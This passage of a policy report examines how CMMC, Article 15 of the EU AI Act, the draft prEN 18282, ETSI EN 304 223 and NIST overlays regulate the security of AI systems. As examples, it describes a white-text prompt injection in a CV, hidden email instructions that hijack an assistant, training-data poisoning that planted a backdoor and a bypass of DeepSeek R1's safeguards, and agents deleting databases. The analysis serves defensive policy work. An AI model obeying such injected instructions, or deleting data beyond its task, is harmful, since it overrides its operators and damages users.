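Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements if they handle controlled information, and they must report cyber incidents within 72 hours. They must also post their self-assessment scores in a government database and have a senior official vouch for their compliance every year. The department said it would do some inspections itself.

The yearly promise has legal force because, under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly or recklessly gives the government a false assurance can owe three times the damages plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share. One settlement over inflated security scores came to $4.6 million. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) argue in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk, because they no longer have an outsider's report to support what they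 tell the government.

This form of liability avoids one of Shavell's main objections. An employee who knows that a score is false can sue without waiting for a breach or tracing any harm, and has a financial reason to do so. But the act punishes false statements, not weak security, so a company that honestly but wrongly believes its AI system is hard to hijack has not committed fraud. Such mistakes will be common in AI, where even specialists often cannot say which defences work.

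### The task force and the state of both schemes

The department set up a task force to review CMMC within 60 days and asked industry for comments. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that, according to Davies, more than 1,100 responses had arrived and over half supported the pause and some reform. This support is not surprising, because many of the respondents would have had to pay for audits. Davies also objected that an audit shows a contractor's security only at one moment, and that CMMC covered data but not factory machinery. The lapses that Verizon recorded between card audits support the first objection, though a self-assessment has the same limitation.

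The comments support the department's case less than that count suggests. *CMMC Pause*, the security company Hive Systems' summary of reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Some respondents complained about the price of outside audits, but they also often blamed their costs on software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion over which information they had to protect. Most of these costs would remain without outside audits.

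The task force's options included clearer marking of sensitive information, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) calls them short- and medium-term steps. At the end of October they were still only options, with no new date for outside audits. In December, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Florida audit firm had sued the department, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking when it stopped the audits.

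The department does not seem to have published the AI framework or the update due to Congress in June. It is now supposed to extend a programme that it might still cancel, which Davies did not rule out in July. The law requires it to build on existing schemes only as far as feasible, so it could attach AI requirements to the self-assessments that remain or write separate rules.

### Poor value or a slow start

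The suspension could mean that outside audits cost more than they are worth. The Pentagon's $102,000 figure comes to $34,000 a year over three years. If a theft from a supplier would do $5 million of harm, the audit would have to cut the yearly chance of one by about 0.7 percentage points to pay for itself. A reduction that large is easy to believe for a company with missile designs and a weak network, but much less so for a careful firm with a few restricted files. Nobody seems to have measured the actual reduction.

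The other explanation is that the audits were a sound idea but the department was too slow to build a market for them. GAO found that the department had not worked out what to do if private firms could not supply enough assessments. Officials planned to fall back on waivers, which GAO warned could undermine the programme. The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the private audit market because it accredits the auditors, defends that market but accepts that CMMC has unnecessary costs, duplicated paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

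The second explanation fits the evidence better, because a shortage was predictable and most of the cost lay elsewhere, but this does not show that the audits would have been good value. The department could test that fairly cheaply by inspecting a random sample of contractors during the pause and comparing the results with the contractors' own scores. Outside audits add little if those scores are accurate, but self-assessment is not an adequate substitute if the inspectors find what the inspector general found in 2022.

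The two explanations lead to different policies for AI. If audits are poor value, the department should rely on self-assessment, fraud penalties and its own test attacks on the systems it buys, which would reveal more than paperwork can. If the problem was a slow start, it should train enough assessors before making their approval compulsory.

Training will take time. The organisations that run CMMC training told GAO they could need up to a year to update their courses and exams after a rule change, and CMMC still uses a version of the NIST standard that NIST replaced in May 2024. A lead assessor must have at least five years of cybersecurity experience, but very few people have spent five years attacking AI agents, and nobody seems to have counted how many could competently audit one. The suspension will make recruitment harder, because people will be less willing to invest in AI audits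 after the government cancelled demand for another kind of audit at four months' notice.

AI audits could start much smaller, however. The companies that host highly capable AI for the Pentagon probably number in the dozens rather than the tens of thousands, and section 1513 gives their systems priority. A small government team could inspect them directly, as the government would at Level 3. But any federal authorisation scheme for frontier developers, such as the one outlined by the research organisation RAND, would compete for the same few specialists.

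## The EU AI Act's cybersecurity duty and the standard it depends on

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists the attacks that the riskiest AI systems have to withstand, and it originally gave many of their makers until August 2026 to comply. Congress, by contrast, told the Pentagon to write security rules for AI and gave it no deadline. The AI Act left the technical detail to European standards bodies, which fell so far behind that the EU postponed the duty a few days before it was due to start.

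### Which systems and which attacks

Article 15 of the act applies only to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys. Others are standalone systems that help people make sensitive decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a university place. The duty falls on the provider, roughly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended act, shows that foreign companies that sell in the EU have the same duty. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate cybersecurity duty.

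Article 15 would usually cover a tool that ranks job applicants but not an assistant that summarises someone's inbox, however easy the assistant was to hijack. Attacking a ranking tool may take little skill. For example, an applicant could add a line in white text to a CV telling the model to rank it first.

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It names data poisoning, adversarial examples, model poisoning (in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component the developer builds on) and confidentiality attacks (which extract information about the training data or the model). It also names "model flaws", which it does not explain. The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. For the CV tool,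 these five verbs might mean the following.

| Verb | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Remove any text that a human reader could not see before the model reads the CV |
| Detect | Flag CVs that contain instructions to the model |
| Respond | Suspend the affected rankings and have a recruiter read those CVs |
| Resolve | Change the software so that the same trick no longer works |
| Control for | Never let the tool reject anyone without a person's approval |

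Prompt injection is missing from the list, as it is from section 1513 of the American act. It fits more easily under the EU article, which covers inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake. The employer invited the CV but did not invite anyone to change the ranking, so a lawyer for the applicant would seem to have only a weak argument that nothing about the CV was unauthorised.

The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out measures that its system does not need. For example, outsiders have little chance to poison the training data of a CV-screening tool that was trained once on a company's own records, but they send it new CVs every day. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the provision as a duty to consider each component separately, including the training data, the model and its inputs. On that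 reading, a provider needs a reason for each measure it leaves out. A provider that wanted to do very little could still argue that most measures were inappropriate, and the article sets no numerical threshold that an inspector could use to rebut the argument.

### How the duty reaches a product

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act. Some providers do this themselves and others need an outside organisation, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

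A harmonised standard makes the check much easier. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write one, assesses the result and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system built to the standard meets the duties the standard covers. Providers don't have to use it, but one that prefers its own methods must show that they meet those duties. ETSI's voluntary standard for AI security gives a provider no such presumption unless the Commission cites it.

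Under some product laws, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can also avoid paying for an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that adding high-risk AI to the product does not remove this option. A weak standard could therefore require too little of the manufacturer and also let it skip an independent check.

Where the law requires an outside assessor, the EU could face a shortage of assessors, as the Pentagon did. Organisations that already assess medical devices and similar products may, under certain conditions, also assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Assessors can apply for full approval under the AI Act at any time, so the gap is avoidable, but only if they apply early and the authorities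 process their applications promptly.

Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. The Commission's AI Office has this role when the system and the general-purpose model it is built on come from the same corporate group, with exceptions in areas such as policing and finance. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and providers may have to withdraw or recall a system. These powers matter most where the provider assessed its own system, because the inspector may be the first outsider to examine it. A breach may also help an injured person's claim in court.

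### Credit for meeting the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider may be able to satisfy part of Article 15 through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include hardware and software. A high-risk AI system that meets those requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. The European Union repeated this rule in its 2026 amendments to make it more visible. A certificate under the older Cybersecurity Act can count in a similar way.

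This credit has an important limit. Suppose the provider of the CV tool declares that it ships secure updates and controls who can log in. Neither precaution prevents white text in a CV from changing the ranking. If the declaration did not cover attacks through the model's inputs, the provider would still have to address them under Article 15.

The standards for this route are also new. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that ETSI had begun the approval process for 17 of them. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first European standard supporting the act came out on 18 November.

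### The draft standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *Artificial intelligence*, usually known as prEN 18282, is meant to fill in Article 15(5). CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies, wrote it through their joint committee on AI. The draft covers high-risk systems over their whole life cycle. It is intended to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure works, which is what providers most need to apply Article 15.

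According to the draft's table of contents, the provider describes the circumstances in which its system operates, identifies weaknesses and threats, decides which risks are relevant, chooses measures, tests them and documents all of this. The draft has separate entries for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for each type of attack named in Article 15. Testing includes attempts to poison the system, fool it and extract information from it, as well as red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

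Some of the draft's definitions are broader than the act's wording. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with material that a system retrieves while running, so it might cover the attack on an agent's memory that Forcepoint described. Its definition of model theft includes copying a model directly, which NIST's taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity. But the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity from its scope, so a provider would need other standards to prevent someone from stealing a model with a stolen password.

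The page counts are less encouraging. Data poisoning has about two pages of measures, but threats to generative AI have at most about one. The section on acceptance criteria, which should settle when a test result is good enough, shares a single page with four other headings. That is probably too little space to set separate pass marks for medical scanners, CV-screening tools and credit scoring. More likely, the draft tells each provider to set its own pass mark and justify it. It also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if its documentation explains why.

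This would roughly match the JRC brief, which accepted that a standard could not prescribe security measures for every AI system in advance and asked instead for specific security objectives and a way to verify them by testing. The objectivity of the draft's criteria therefore depends mostly on how tightly it controls the tests. If providers can choose an easy attack to test against and set their own pass mark, two CV tools with very different weaknesses could both pass.

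The provisions for staff and management also look weak. Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while several other EU security laws also require organisational measures, as Nolte and colleagues point out. The draft's scope includes both kinds, but its annex on organisational controls only recommends them, and the JRC brief says that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. Many attacks on AI need an organisational response. With the CV tool, for example, someone has to read the alerts and have the authority to stop using the tool.

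### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission formally asked for the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by 30 April 2025. The JRC brief reported in 2024 that work was already slower than expected because the experts often struggled to agree even on what each standard should cover. It said providers would need the finished texts well before August 2026.

By October 2025 the delay was so serious that the two organisations changed their procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small group of experts assigned to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, the organisations could skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves months, but a security standard could be published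 with a flaw that a commenter had already pointed out.

The cybersecurity draft went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments from 15 May to 15 July and priced copies of the draft at €149.80 or more (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft's catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Even after publication, meeting the standard would create no presumption of conformity with the Act until the Commission cited it. On 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for a more open process for developing AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

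By then, Regulation 2026/1744 had moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* shows that the delay covers all the high-risk requirements, including those unrelated to security. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and late preparations by national governments. The law firm Cooley considers the missing standards the main reason for postponing the duties on stand-alone systems.

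The new timetable is still tight. The quality management standard was about to enter its enquiry in October 2025, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation a year later, on 19 October 2026. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be cited around May 2027, leaving providers of stand-alone systems about seven months to apply it. The cybersecurity draft also relies on each provider's wider risk management process, which has its own standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German enquiry on the draft risk management standard did not open until 11 September 2026. If citation again took a year, these providers would have less than three months to apply that standard.

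Postponing the duty was reasonable, because without standards every provider would have had to work out for itself how to show compliance, and small firms would have found that hardest. The treatment of older systems is harder to defend. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards without additional obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, and its maker would have a reason to avoid any major redesign, including one that made the tool harder to attack.

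The amendments also reduced the number of systems covered. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, for which the Commission must write requirements under a separate law. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance, if its failure would not endanger anyone.

### What Article 15 leaves unclear

The most basic uncertainty is how secure a system has to be, because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of security. Nolte and colleagues infer from other parts of the act that this level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that some risk may remain if it is acceptable overall. Protection that was appropriate at launch may therefore become inadequate when better defences appear.

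The act also separates robustness, which concerns accidents and errors, from cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that lawmakers chose a slightly lower standard for attacks because providers have less control over them. But if a hospital's scanner misreads an image, the hospital may never learn whether someone altered the image or the equipment was faulty, so it may not know which standard the scanner failed. The Cybersecurity Act makes the distinction less clear because its definition of cybersecurity includes accidents, and a certificate under that law can count towards Article 15.

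Robustness is also difficult to measure. Researchers often judge it by the gap between a model's accuracy on normal inputs and on altered ones. Suppose one model gets 95% of normal cases right and 70% under attack, while another gets 80% and 65%. The second looks more robust because its gap is smaller, although the first is more accurate in both conditions. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever measure makes their system look best.

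The act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their life cycle but does not specify how to measure this. The requirement is especially hard to apply to security because a model that never changes can become easier to fool as attackers invent new methods. A provider may therefore have to keep improving its defences to maintain the same level of security.

Nolte and colleagues propose a useful test, in which a weakness is specific to AI if replacing the AI model with ordinary rules written by people would remove it. If a simple keyword search ranked the CVs, an instruction to "rank this applicant first" would have no effect, so that weakness is specific to AI. A stolen administrator's password is not an AI-specific weakness, because it would be just as dangerous after the change. The test is less helpful for interpreting "model flaws". Programmers usually use "flaw" for a coding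 mistake, but the attacks listed beside the term can succeed against a model that works as its makers intended. Nolte and colleagues would read it as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific weakness, which is sensible but adds little to the rest of the list.

### Broad law, precise tests

Article 15's broad wording has remained useful so far. Lawmakers finished the act before AI agents were in wide use, yet the article can still cover hidden instructions in a CV. If it had required a particular defence, that defence might already be obsolete, and changing the law would be slow. Even the urgent amendments of 2026 took eight months from proposal to publication. Because "appropriate" security can mean more for a medical device than for a toy, the broad wording also avoids a problem in Shavell's model, where the regulator has to set one standard for every firm.

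But a firm cannot tell from the word "appropriate" how secure its system must be. Suppose tests show that white text fools the CV tool 3% of the time. If 50 of 1,000 applicants try it, one or two will succeed on average. The provider could argue that nobody has a better defence, while a rejected applicant could argue that a cheat took the job. Article 15 does not settle the dispute, and an authority might hesitate to fine the provider when there is no set target for it to meet.

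This uncertainty does the most harm among the firms the law most needs to improve. In its impact assessment, which Nolte and colleagues quote, the Commission accepted that most firms would make their products accurate and robust anyway, and justified the rules by the need to make "substandard operators" improve. Under a vague duty, a careful firm will probably spend more than it needs to, while a careless one will do little and claim that its measures are appropriate.

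It makes sense to keep the law broad and put the detail in a standard, which is easier to revise. CEN-CENELEC has promised to start on the next version of its AI standards as soon as it publishes the first. But this division works only if the standard is precise, and prEN 18282 may turn out to be nearly as open-ended as the article it supports. The standard would help most by specifying how many attempts the tester makes, how much the tester knows about the system, and what counts as a success. The draft has sections on test design and on the attacker's knowledge, so it may already do some of this. Even without a pass mark, common tests would let an inspector compare CV tools and ask the maker of the worst one to explain its result.

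## A voluntary baseline from standards bodies: the UK code, ETSI and NIST

While the AI Act's cybersecurity standard was still in draft, ETSI finished a shorter, more general one, EN 304 223. It covers almost any AI system in real use, including the inbox assistants that Article 15 usually leaves out, and no law requires anyone to follow it. Most of its wording comes from a code of practice that the British government published in January 2025.

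### From British code to European standard

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for comments on a draft code between May and August 2024. It planned to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard. According to DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, it received 123 responses, and 80% supported the plan. Most came from organisations, including industry associations writing for their members. The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), has 13 principles, up from 12 in the draft.

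ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in less than three months and announced it on 23 April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). A specification needs only ETSI's own approval, while a European standard also goes to a vote of national standards bodies. That vote ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the resulting standard was ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

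The process took 19 months from the start of the British consultation. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, will have taken about 44 months from the Commission's request if it appears in January 2027 as planned. ETSI had the advantage of starting from a complete text, and its members had less to fight over because its standard creates no presumption that a product is legal.

The text barely changed between the UK code and the European standard, which kept some of the code's mistakes. The standard still explains one of its categories by referring to "the voluntary Code". It also defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems", presumably by mistake. Neither error does much harm, but they suggest that few people read the text closely before approving it.

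### What the 13 principles require

The principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and are divided into 72 provisions. Of these, 49 contain a requirement, marked by the word "shall", which an organisation must meet if it claims to follow the standard. The other 23 contain only recommendations, marked by "should".

| Phase | What the principles cover | Provisions | With a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
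| Design | Staff training, secure design, threat assessment, human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Development | Protecting assets, infrastructure and the supply chain; documentation; testing | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | Informing and supporting users | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | Disposing of data and models | 2 | 2 |

Maintenance has the smallest share of requirements. The standard requires the organisation running a system to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. Developers must test every system they release, but the standard only recommends using independent testers. Firms let recurring tasks lapse even when the payment card rules required them, so they will probably neglect optional ones more.

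Principle 8, on documentation, deals with poisoned data. A developer that trains a model on public data must record how it obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses it. The developer should also record each web page's address and when it copied the page. ETSI asks for these records because developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all.

That is a realistic assumption. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If a training set held 100 million documents, a random check of 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the 250. Records help once somebody reports an attack. In 2025, for example, a security researcher planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its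 R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. A developer with good records could look up whether and when it had copied those repositories. It would still have to remove the poison from the model, which could mean retraining it.

Another provision requires developers to check and clean their data, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly.

Prompt injection gets less attention. The standard's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. The closest provision, under principle 2 on secure design, requires that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Taken literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for a language model that reads emails from strangers.

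DSIT commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which makes the duty more manageable by treating it as a design process. The developer lists the likely threats, chooses a control for each and links each control to a test. For a chatbot, the guide suggests input validation, or screening text before the model acts on it. This would stop crude attacks, but an attacker can phrase the same instruction in too many ways for screening to catch them all.

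Another provision under principle 2 would protect the inbox assistant better. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to do its job. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it, so the instruction "forward the latest invoices to this address" would fail even if the model followed it. The provision is less useful for an assistant that also answers email, because its maker can fairly say that it needs permission to send messages.

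Developers must also tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. A company that sold the assistant would therefore have to warn customers that hidden instructions might hijack it, a warning few would otherwise get.

Operators must apply controls to the risks they find. The largest gap is that they may take into account the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when deciding which protections to buy. The firm in the earlier example of Shavell's model, which refused to buy a worthwhile defence, could still refuse it and claim to follow the standard.

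Checking such a claim would be difficult anyway. Sotiropoulos left out how to verify that an organisation meets each provision, since standards bodies have a separate process for that. ETSI's companion document on the subject, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Who writes the standards

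ETSI (2026) reports more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including companies of all sizes, universities and governments. But most of the people who draft standards have employers that will pay for months of meetings, which favours large firms. Companies with a higher turnover also pay higher ETSI membership fees and get more votes. In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes than bodies representing whole groups of interested parties. Large firms could use this influence to write requirements that they already meet or that smaller rivals cannot afford.

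Defenders of the system reply that large firms know the most about how AI systems fail, and that a standard written without them would be impractical. National standards bodies also have the final vote on a European standard.

EN 304 223 gives the complaint only limited support. The firms at ETSI can't have shaped the standard much, because it is so close to the British government's code. They may have had more influence earlier, through the industry associations that answered the consultation. Six of the 25 documents in the standard's reference list also come wholly or partly from companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. But the guide makes allowances for small developers. In one example, a small team skips a formal risk management framework and describes its risk assessments on an internal wiki page.

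### NIST's overlays and its work on agents

NIST is taking a more detailed approach in the United States. It publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to use. It is now writing "overlays" for AI, which select and adapt the controls that matter for a particular kind of system. For example, the catalogue has a general control on giving users and programs as few permissions as possible, and an overlay could specify what that means for an assistant that reads email from strangers.

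NIST has proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents and groups of agents working together. ExecutiveGov gives the example of an office assistant that creates calendar entries. Progress has been slow. In January 2026 NIST (2026) released an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts, and asked for comments on the outline's structure. In August its project page still described all the uses as proposed. The overlays for agents, which would help most against prompt injection, do not seem close to completion.

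Other NIST work addresses some of the same issues. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which the overlays would complement, and a request for ideas on measuring and improving the security of agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also tested agent hijacking and found that attackers could make agents run code on a user's computer, copy entire cloud file stores and send personalised phishing emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

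An engineer would probably get more from a finished overlay than from ETSI's short provisions, and federal agencies already have staff who know the catalogue. But an organisation deploying an agent can use the ETSI standard now.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard can become compulsory for a firm without any change in the law, most directly through contracts. The ETSI standard encourages this. An organisation that follows the standard must investigate any outside provider it works with, and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. If a large bank adopted it, dozens of software suppliers might have to do the same to keep the bank's business.

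Governments can do this on a larger scale because they buy so much. The NIST standard behind CMMC, for example, binds defence contractors only because the Pentagon put it in their contracts.

Insurers could offer lower premiums to firms that follow a standard. Schwarcz and Wolff's research suggests that insurers won't offer many such discounts until they can cheaply check whether a firm follows the standard it claims to.

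Regulators can adopt a standard, as Britain later did with parts of its voluntary code for internet-connected devices. The EU has not done this with EN 304 223. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard.

Courts can also use a published standard as a guide to reasonable care, or to decide whether a firm qualifies for a liability shield (a "safe harbour") like Ohio's. A firm that ignored EN 304 223 could not easily blame the expense, since the standard is free to download. But because the wording is loose, a firm that followit could argue that it had met the accepted standard even if its defences were poor.

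### Uptake and the Cyber Essentials figure

Nobody seems to have published a count of the organisations that follow the British code or the ETSI standard, or measured whether those organisations suffer fewer attacks. Without a certificate, it is hard to tell who follows them. The British government has not made the code especially prominent. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) promised to update the code to match ETSI's version, but the page showed no update by May 2026.

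The closest British precedent with a track record is Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for ordinary cybersecurity that the government launched in 2014. It covers five basic precautions: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control over who has access, and protection against malware. The government requires it for some of its contracts, but only tens of thousands of organisations hold a certificate, in a country with well over a million employers.

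The government's main evidence for the scheme is that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Self-selection weakens this evidence, as it did the survey of PCI-compliant firms. Suppose that careful firms make claims at a rate of 1% a year and careless firms at 5%, and that the certificate makes no difference to either. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of uncertified firms are, certified firms will claim at a rate of 1.4% and uncertified firms at 3.8%. Certified firms would still make 63% fewer claims.

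But self-selection on that scale would explain only part of the figure. To make 92% fewer claims than the others in this example, certified firms would have to claim at a rate of 0.3%, so the scheme would still have cut their claims by 78%. If the certificate had no effect, careless firms would have to claim more than 12 times as often as careful ones to produce the same gap. Other differences could explain some of it. Certified firms may be smaller or in safer industries, and many small firms get free insurance with their certificate and may forget they can claim on it. Cyber Essentials probably reduces claims, but by less than 92%.

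The result may not carry over to AI. Several of the five precautions work because they close known holes, as software updates do, and most attacks on ordinary firms use known holes. The same precautions would help stop a thief from copying model weights, but would do nothing about an email that hijacks an AI assistant. The ETSI standard relies on broader duties to deal with such emails, and those duties are harder to check.

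### Security as a way to speed adoption

Some advocates of voluntary standards argue that better security would speed up AI adoption. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes this case. CAISI has said that worries about agent security "hinder adoption today" in federal agencies, and many organisations cite the lack of reliable standards as a reason to delay. Mahmood proposes voluntary guidance from CAISI that each organisation could adapt to its own risks, so that a small business would not need the same protections as an intelligence agency.

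Mahmood also thinks competition law discourages cooperation. AI companies worry that sharing information about threats or agreeing on security measures could look like collusion. In December 2024, the US government withdrew the guidelines explaining what rivals may do together. New guidance would cost very little and help whether the standards were voluntary or compulsory.

The claim about adoption is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly what officials and companies say about their own reasons. Nobody seems to have checked whether organisations adopted agents faster after a standard appeared. Some of the organisations' fears also have little to do with attackers. Two of Mahmood's main examples, an agent that deleted a company's live database and another that began deleting a researcher's inbox, were malfunctions. Better defences against hijacking would not have helped in either case,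 though limits on what the agents could do would have.

Mahmood points out that monitoring agents is expensive, and that a company that pays for it alone has less to spend on keeping up with its competitors. Purely voluntary guidance would tell the company what to do without removing that disadvantage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend voluntary frameworks from NIST, but warn that market incentives alone are unlikely to produce enough investment in protecting models from tampering. Mahmood goes further and suggests that Congress could impose minimum security standards on all large AI developers within months.

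Customers can reward a secure product only if they can tell which products are secure. A supplier's own statement that it follows a standard helps them little, especially when the standard lets the supplier set its own tolerance for risk. Mahmood proposed that the Pentagon make security standards against poisoning a condition of its AI contracts, which would give the Pentagon a reason to check. Two months later, the Pentagon suspended the outside audits it had planned for ordinary cybersecurity.

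## Technical mandates: from banned default passwords to robustness tests for AI

In 2018 the British government published a voluntary code of 13 guidelines for internet-connected products such as smart speakers, cameras and doorbells. The first was to stop giving every unit the same password. *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an impact assessment by DCMS, then the ministry in charge of digital policy, estimated that only 1.8% of manufacturers had publicly committed to the code. Parliament later passed a law that let ministers make three of the guidelines compulsory, including the one on passwords.

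The ban on default passwords is about as simple as a technical mandate can be, and most of the conditions that make it workable are missing for AI systems.

### The ban on default passwords

Many devices used to ship with a default password, such as "admin", that was the same on every unit. An attacker who knew it could try it on every such device connected to the internet. According to *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020), the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, gained access to so many devices this way.

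Since 29 April 2024, the UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Regulations 2023* have required a password to be unique to the individual product unless the user sets it. Manufacturers cannot generate the unique passwords with a counter ("password1", "password2") or from public information. They can use the serial number only if they scramble it with a sound cryptographic method. The rule applies once a device is out of its factory state, so a camera can still be sold with a shared password if the owner has to replace it during set-up, and the regulations allow the owner to choose a weak one such as "123456".

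Even this rule is partly vague, because it forbids passwords that are guessable in a way "unacceptable as part of good industry practice", which depends on what a skilled cryptographer would do. Shipping every unit with the password "admin" is plainly illegal, so the vagueness matters only in borderline cases.

The other two requirements are that manufacturers publish a contact for reporting security flaws, with details of when people will get a reply, and state how long they will supply security updates. The UK Government's *Regulations*, a guide for businesses, lists the exceptions, which include medical devices, smart meters and most laptops.

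Manufacturers must write their own statement of compliance for each product. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* notes that the law doesn't require outside testing. Manufacturers can also satisfy the password rule by following the matching provisions of ETSI's standard for connected devices, or by holding a current Japanese or Singaporean security label. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day while a breach continues.

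The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law. Its inspectors can catch the worst offenders by buying two identical cameras and comparing the passwords. If the passwords match and the set-up process doesn't replace them, the manufacturer has broken the law. Different passwords don't prove compliance, because the manufacturer might have derived them from the serial numbers. An inspector would need more units or the manufacturer's records to find out.

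### Whether manufacturers comply

Most of the published evidence covers all three requirements together. In its first year enforcing the law, OPSS assessed 82 products and found that 75% of those within the law's scope did not fully comply. It did not report how many failed the password requirement.

The rule on reporting flaws could account for most of those failures. Panesar, Neve and colleagues checked 491 manufacturers worldwide for *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2026). Only 27.7% had both a policy for receiving reports and some information about when to expect a response, which is roughly what the British rule requires. If the products OPSS assessed came from similar companies, about 72% would have failed on this requirement alone. Products on sale in Britain may do better, since every popular manufacturer sampled at three British retailers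 had a reporting policy.

Many manufacturers seem to have stopped using shared passwords before the ban. In a survey for DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), 17 of 33 manufacturers said that all their products met the password rule, and most of the others expected to comply by the deadline. But the researchers had identified 394 manufacturers, and the true rate was probably lower because some refused to take part, fearing the consequences of admitting that they did not comply.

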